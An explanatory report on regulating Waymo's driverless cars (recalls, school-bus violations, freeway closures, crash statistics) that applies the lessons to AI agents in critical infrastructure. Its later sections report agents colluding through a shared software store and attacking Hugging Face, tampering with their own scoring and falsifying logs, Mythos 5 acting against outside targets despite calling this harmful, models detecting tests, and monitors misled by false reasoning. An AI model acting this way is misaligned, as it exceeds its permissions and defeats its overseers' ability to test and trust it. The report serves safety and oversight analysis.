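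In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. In the United States a recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. For driverless cars the fix is usually a wireless software update, so the cars may stay in service. The school district reported more illegal passes of its buses after the recall, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. If that investigation takes 20 months, as the Tempe one did, the final report would come out around September 2027.

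On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut off power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and some cars stayed stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo paused its service that evening and later announced an update to give the cars information about outages. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

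Asking a person for help is a reasonable fallback when one car cannot work out what to do. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once, so the company needs enough remote workers for the worst day. It could test this in advance by simulating a citywide outage and measuring how long the cars wait for an answer.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* now set standards for remote staff. They also create emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. Companies that do not comply may face restrictions or suspension. The zones would not have helped a car already stuck at a dark traffic signal waiting for instructions.

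### Closed freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to selected passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 (ABC7 Bay Area, *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area*, 2025). Six months later, a Bay Area passenger described a car speeding through cones and past construction trucks on a closed freeway, with police in pursuit (SFist, 2026). Waymo suspended its freeway service.

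In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The problem returned after Waymo resumed freeway driving. In November 2026 the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Fortune reported that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing.

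Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country but kept its cars running on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). More recalls followed, which Chen (2026) describes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One still had no fix at the end of November, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

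The June recall did not solve the whole problem. Closures range from a ramp closed by signs to a line of patrol cars driving slowly across all lanes, so a fix that works for one type can fail for another. Road authorities know about planned closures in advance, so the channel the AAMVA wants for telling operators about roadworks would help with these.

### The claim of 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Fortune reported in November.

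Waymo's researchers explained their method in a 2025 article in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered an earlier 56.7 million miles. They count the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA. For human drivers, they use police crash records and mileage from the same areas, limited to similar roads and vehicles, and give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They then raise the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. The reduction is

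1 − *W* / (*H* / 0.68)

where *W* is Waymo's number of injury crashes per mile and *H* is the number that police record for human drivers. If the new figure uses the same adjustment, an 82% reduction means that *W* is 18% of *H*/0.68, which is about 26% of *H*. Without the adjustment, the reduction would therefore be about 74%. Dropping the adjustment would be unfair to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that police might never have recorded. Its cars would still come out well ahead.

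Outsiders can check part of Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because NHTSA publishes the crash reports. But Waymo chose the comparison, and critics object to it. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average does not excuse careless driving in particular situations, or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The human average is also an easier benchmark than the UN's "competent and careful" driver. The figure covers injuries, and deaths are too rare to support firm conclusions at this mileage. Freeway rides began only in November 2025, so nearly all the miles must come from city streets, and the figure is weak evidence about freeways.

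### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose that human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. With 82% fewer, driverless cars would have about 194. If each of the 13 drives into construction zones had a one in twenty chance of injuring someone, together they would add 0.65 expected injury crashes, too few to notice in the average. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child adds no injury crash to the total.

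Every Waymo car runs much the same software, so a gap in it exists across the fleet, whereas one human driver ignoring a bus is little evidence that the next one will. Police for the Austin school district said that 98% of drivers who receive one ticket for passing a bus never receive another, but Waymo's cars kept committing violations after the company's updates. The comparison is slightly unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, but it explains why the district lost patience.

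Human drivers also pass stopped buses, tens of millions of times a year according to surveys of US bus drivers. Waymo's cars may well pass a smaller share of the stopped buses they encounter, but checking this would require the company to publish how many they encountered as well as how many they passed.

That count would also show whether a fix works. By the formula used for the queue sign, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. A large fleet could collect that many fairly quickly, and the operator could do much of the testing with staff and a borrowed bus before the update reached the public. NHTSA could ask for such evidence before treating a recall as complete.

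### Who can investigate, and what they can enforce

| Power | Who holds it | What it can achieve | Weakness in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-reporting order | NHTSA | Fines for late or incomplete reports | It covers crashes, not traffic violations without one |
| Recall | The company files it, and NHTSA can press for one | A fix for every affected car | The mistakes recurred after the fix |
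| Operating permit | California DMV | Restriction or suspension within weeks | Some states have no comparable permit |
| Safety investigation | NTSB | A detailed public account of the causes | It takes a long time, and nobody has to follow the recommendations |
| No-blame inspectors | UK government (planned) | Investigation separate from prosecution | They have not started work |

The reporting order does not require a report when a driverless car passes a school bus or enters a closure without hitting anything. This gap matters most for Waymo, whose failures of this kind came to light through a school district and a passenger with a phone.

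The order has also become weaker. The version that applied to Cruise required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days for serious crashes and dropped the ten-day update. The longer deadline could produce better first reports, since Cruise's paralegal wrote the company's first report in a few hours. But dropping the update removes one point at which someone has to check the facts again.

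Permit restrictions in California have had the fastest effect. The DMV could stop Cruise and take Waymo off the freeways without a finished investigation or proof of a crime. It could also limit Waymo's restriction to the freeways, where the problem was, so the city service kept running. Such a power can be misused or applied in haste, so the company needs a way to appeal, but a recall alone had not kept Waymo's cars out of road closures.

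Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles in order to learn from them, not to establish fault or liability. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information, which is close to what Cruise did. An engineer could therefore speak openly to an inspector about a design mistake, while a company that hid the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian could still be prosecuted.

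The government intends to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Like the NTSB, the inspectors will depend on others to act on their findings. They will also need enough staff to examine incidents in which nobody was hurt.

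## Applying transport practice to more capable AI in critical infrastructure

Investigators could explain the Tempe and San Francisco crashes partly because each involved a car built for one task and a detailed log. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, has no single task. A large language model produces text and code in response to written instructions, and developers can also run it as an agent that takes many steps on a computer to reach a goal. Operators can connect these models to roads, power grids and waterworks, although nobody designed them for those uses.

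### What operators and attackers are connecting

Researchers have tested language models as traffic signal controllers since 2023. In *LLMLight* (2023), Lai, Xu and colleagues described the queues at a simulated junction in words, and the model chose which of four combinations of traffic movements got the next green light. A road authority could also give an AI agent access to its camera feeds, sign software and staff email, and have it manage the response to a crash from the first report until the road reopens. The agent could then take any action its accounts permit, instead of only choosing the next green light.

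General-purpose models can already operate unfamiliar industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test by the US contractor Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, moved physical equipment, and got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. A real site could be harder, since staff there might notice an intruder, but the test shows that a model does not need special training to do damage in a control system.

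Transport authorities may have to deal with AI-enabled attacks even if they never buy a language model themselves. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported on 1 December 2026 that it had responded to numerous intrusions, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) adds that these tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. In August, federal agencies had warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026), and the federal transit regulator flagged that warning to transit operators (Bureaucracy Times, *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems*, 2026).

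For operators who want AI near their equipment, the main government guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It favors designs in which the control system sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. It also advises operators to keep people accountable and plan for AI failures.

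Two further US documents, both voluntary, followed in October 2026. One covers the security of the closed environments in which developers test their most advanced models, and recommends independent testing (Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The other lists ten practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

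Most of this advice assumes that staff can take over when the AI fails. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The U.S. Department of Transportation requires its branches to keep a way of working without high-impact AI, but this fallback is weak if staff have not practised it for longer than two days.

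Transport authorities rely on four practices to keep learned systems safe, and each depends on a condition that general-purpose AI may not meet.

| Practice | Condition | Where the condition held |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety guards | A simple rule can check each action before it takes effect | Speed limits on Interstate 24 |
| Testing before release | The system behaves in tests as it will in use | England's stopped-vehicle radar |
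| Fleet statistics | There are many comparable trials, and each failure stays small | Waymo's driverless miles |
| Independent investigation | Investigators have reliable records, access and legal powers | The Tempe crash |

### Guards need actions that a rule can check

The 34 westbound signs on Interstate 24 can show 5³⁴ (about 6 × 10²³) combinations of speeds. A program can still check any combination by comparing the 33 pairs of neighbouring signs, because the danger is a steep drop in posted speed from one sign to the next. The number of possible actions matters less than whether a rule can judge each small part of an action separately.

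A language model that picks green lights meets this condition. The cabinet can block conflicting greens and enforce minimum crossing times whether the choice came from a timer, a small neural network or a very large one. As in Tennessee, these checks do not catch choices that are permitted but bad.

An agent with general access to computers does not meet the condition, because a sequence of steps can be harmful even if each step is permitted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, describes an example. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test with agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through a shared software store that they needed for ordinary work, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule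 based only on whether an agent had permission to use the store would have allowed the messages.

The agent must also be unable to change the guard. Many of the agents in the OpenAI test worked on ways to tamper with the software that scored them. A software check that runs on the same server as the agent is exposed to such tampering, but a signal cabinet's conflict circuit is safe from it if the circuit is separate hardware that no network command can change.

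Since fixed rules can't judge a long sequence of steps, developers usually have a second AI model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this as typical practice, but found in its testing that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The agent's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident at the developer Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct, because the agent's reasoning contained a false justification for it. An AI monitor is a learned component with its own miss rate, so unlike a rule about neighbouring signs, it needs its own evidence.

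A road authority can restore the condition by limiting what the agent can do. The agent could read the camera feeds and draft a response to a crash, but it could only send a choice from a fixed menu of sign and signal plans, and a separate program would check that choice. The authority would lose much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive, but its engineers already know how to guard a system like this.

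### Tests need a system that behaves the same in use

Transport regulators have already dealt with machines that behaved differently under test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. European regulators have since added emissions tests on public roads. Volkswagen's case was simpler in one respect, because people had written the software and investigators could find it. A language model could behave differently under test without anyone writing such a rule, because the text of a test often contains clues that it is a test.

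The best evidence on how often this happens comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

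Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute then built 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. In each scenario, the model could progress from looking at an outside target to attacking it. No real system was involved.

| Model (developer) | Runs that reached the final, most harmful stage | Main reason the model gave when it held back | Runs in which its reasoning called the test environment's responses fabricated |
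|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
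| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it correctly identified the exercise's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't attribute the improvement to better training. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

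An example with invented numbers shows why the test results can't settle the matter. Suppose two models each take a harmful shortcut in 10% of tasks, but never when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 2% of tests and the newer one 90%. The measured rates are then 9.8% and 1%, which looks like a nearly tenfold improvement, although both models still take the shortcut in 10% of real tasks.

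Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that correctly concludes that its target is simulated may take an action it would refuse on a real network. This makes the 32% for GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, because some models have also described real systems as simulated. That advice is sensible for a road authority, since an agent that mistook a live tunnel for an exercise could do great harm.

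GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, mostly because something blocked it. A test that records only outcomes would rank it level with Opus 5.5, so a score of zero can be misleading. An operator that gave GPT-5.5 better tools might get a different result.

An assurance case needs observations of what a model does, because the model's answers to safety questions are weak evidence about its actions. The researchers replayed the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that going ahead would be harmful, yet it went ahead in every run. It still did so in 3 of 25 runs when its notes included an explicit instruction not to attack. Most of the other models in this part of the study showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

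These were hacking exercises with safeguards off, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a model would run a control room. The study also relies on a model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete, to infer what it recognised. But the problem extends beyond one developer or one exercise. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

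The open-loop running that Tennessee used, in which the controller received live data but its outputs were not applied, partly addresses the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. This is close to ideal for a model that only recommends actions, because live data contain none of the artificial details that give a simulation away. It works less well for an agent that acts and then checks the result. If the agent closes a lane and the cameras show traffic still using it, the agent can tell that it is being tested. To test such an agent, the authority would have to let it act on a small scale under close supervision, where mistakes have real consequences.

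### Fleet statistics need many small, comparable failures

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because a mile on a city street is a fairly standard unit, and because the company can keep operating after each crash and learn from it. Language models have been used many more times than Waymo's cars have driven miles, but the uses have little in common. Even a billion harmless conversations about recipes would not be evidence that a model can safely decide when to close a tunnel.

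Transport practice would work for some uses of more capable AI in infrastructure. If a thousand junctions ran the same language model behind the same safeguards, each signal cycle would be a comparable trial, and a poor choice would delay a few drivers by a minute. An authority could compare delay and crashes at those junctions with those at similar junctions without the model, as it would for any other controller.

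Failures also have to be independent, and the agents in the OpenAI test were far from it. They were mostly copies of one model, and they influenced each other through their messages. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of trials and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, *n*ₑ is about 10. If 1,200 independent agents all behaved well, the highest failure rate consistent with that record would be about 0.25%, at 95% confidence. With the equivalent of 10 trials it would be about 26%. A developer that reports thousands of clean runs by copies of the same model may have much less evidence than the number suggests.

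The condition also requires failures to stay small, which isn't true of the systems people worry about most. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an AI system causes a regional blackout less than once in 1,000 years of operation. By the calculation RAND used for car deaths, the regulator would need about 3,000 system-years without a blackout. A hundred regions running the same software would take 30 years to accumulate that record, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. A more precise estimate would require some blackouts to happen, which nobody would accept.

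The usual workaround is to count near misses, which are more common. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of such incidents across the major developers and wants AI companies to log them systematically. As with the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed, the log would also have to include how many comparable tasks the agents carried out.

### Investigators need records, access and powers

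METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing so far to a crash investigation for advanced AI. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises at the company's invitation. The inquiry differed from the Tempe investigation mainly in who controlled it.

| | Tempe crash, 2018 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
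| Investigator | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), under federal law | METR, by agreement with OpenAI |
| Scope | The car, the operator, the company and the state | Seven agreed questions about a period of 18 days |
| Time | 20 months | Six days on site, with a report about six weeks after the period ended |
| Records | Uber's log, which investigators could check against Volvo's separate units | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
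| Access to the machine | Tests with the same car | No ability to run the main model |
| Publication | The board's decision | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its planned fixes and how the behaviour arose in training. The NTSB's most useful findings at Uber concerned the company, not the software. An inquiry limited to the agents' conduct could not have reached similar findings about OpenAI.

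METR found the company cooperative within those limits. OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, and nine of its researchers answered questions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because it can use subpoenas.

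More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified, a problem crash investigators rarely face. METR judged the cases it found to be small and easy to spot. It saw no sign of larger ones but could not rule them out. An operator that connects an agent to a control room should keep the logs on equipment that the agent can read from but not write to. Ideally, the operator would also have a separate record from the signs or pumps, like the one from Volvo's units.

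There was also too much text for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. Those agents missed data, made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

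Later inquiries have had better terms. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to examine Anthropic's incidents, and the UK institute is also sharing the transcripts from its July test with METR. Both Anthropic and the institute had a stake in the explanation, because the institute ran the test and Anthropic built the model. But this access is still voluntary, so a company that expected to look bad could refuse it or give a partial account, as Cruise did about the woman its car dragged.

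### Safety cases written for advanced AI

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examine how well safety cases transfer to AI. They write that engineers in aviation and nuclear power build to a precise specification, list the hazards by systematic analysis and can expect the same input to give the same output. Once the engineers have validated a system, its safety case stays fairly stable until the next design change.

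They give three reasons why this does not work for general-purpose AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare its output with, so they argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody certified those either. And a supplier may change a model without telling the organisations that build on it.

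Driverless cars share some of these problems, since their software is also learned and often updated. Their makers keep the safety argument manageable by limiting it to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. A road authority could similarly write a safety case for a specific use of a language model instead of for the model itself. Engineers can test the claim that "this model, with these permissions, drafts crash responses that a separate program checks", but not the general claim that "this model is safe".

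Several researchers have published outlines of safety cases for advanced models. Goemans and colleagues set out how a developer could argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and Lee and colleagues build on their template. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, external controls would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy despite being capable of causing one, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

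The choice of safety arguments for AI in critical infrastructure is narrowing. After the Booz Allen test, few developers of leading models could credibly argue that their model is unable to interfere with industrial equipment. An argument from trustworthiness relies on behaviour in tests, which the UK institute's results put in doubt, and having other AI models vouch for the system raises the question of whether those models are trustworthy. The remaining argument is control, which is the most familiar to transport engineers because it relies on guards, permissions and fallbacks, and it does not require anybody to know why the model behaves as it does.

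Lee and colleagues propose their own templates and a shared registry where regulators could follow a case from one version of a system to the next. The registry would help with unannounced changes only if the supplier took part. A road authority can deal with the problem sooner by requiring in its contract a fixed model version and enough time to rerun its tests before any change. National Highways' rule about storing old models is harder to apply because the supplier of a language model seldom hands over a copy.

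The paper's case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. This is a reasonable starting point, but it gives a water company little evidence about whether the templates would work for chlorine dosing, because an overdose, unlike a poor tender decision, can't be reversed.

### An investigation board for AI and the case against the comparison

People who want an accident board for AI start with access. In July 2026 METR set out the questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it would need. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it, and wants independent researchers to do this work or at least review it. In September its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written evidence on agent incidents (METR). Some critics of the OpenAI inquiry go further and want Congress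 to compel access once an incident passes a set level of severity. They object that OpenAI set restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation.

In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that a bipartisan bill in Congress would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. The bill came during a series of technology outages. Lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

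Sceptics argue that transport practice is less useful for AI than the comparison suggests. Lee and colleagues make the most careful version of this argument, though they conclude that safety cases need rebuilding for AI, not abandoning. The argument also has some force against an investigation board. Crash investigators can use physics to explain a crash, and the wreckage does not change while they work. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a neural network develops a tendency to ignore limits, so a board might produce an excellent timeline without finding a cause. The NTSB's 20 months would also be too slow, since the developer would probably have replaced the model before the report appeared. Publishing a detailed account of how an agent broke into a network could also help the next attacker, a risk that is much smaller with reports on plane crashes.

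These objections seem stronger against mandatory safety cases than against a board. If the law required a safety case before release, developers would have to defend a claim about future behaviour using tests that the model may recognise as tests, and regulators would have to judge the result. Leveson's complaint that people writing safety cases look for evidence of safety would apply more strongly to such ambiguous evidence. A board needs only preserved records and the right to see them. METR reached useful findings about six weeks after the period it examined, without a settled theory of why models misbehave, and with legal powers it could have asked about the company too. A board could also withhold attack details from its public report, much as METR and OpenAI agreed on wording for what they left out.

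A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about, and current reporting laws have gaps. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, but disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an agent that got into a control room's computers but hurt nobody. Both laws put the duty to report on the developer, which may never learn what its model did at a customer's site. The October list of practices for rogue agents covers reporting but is voluntary.
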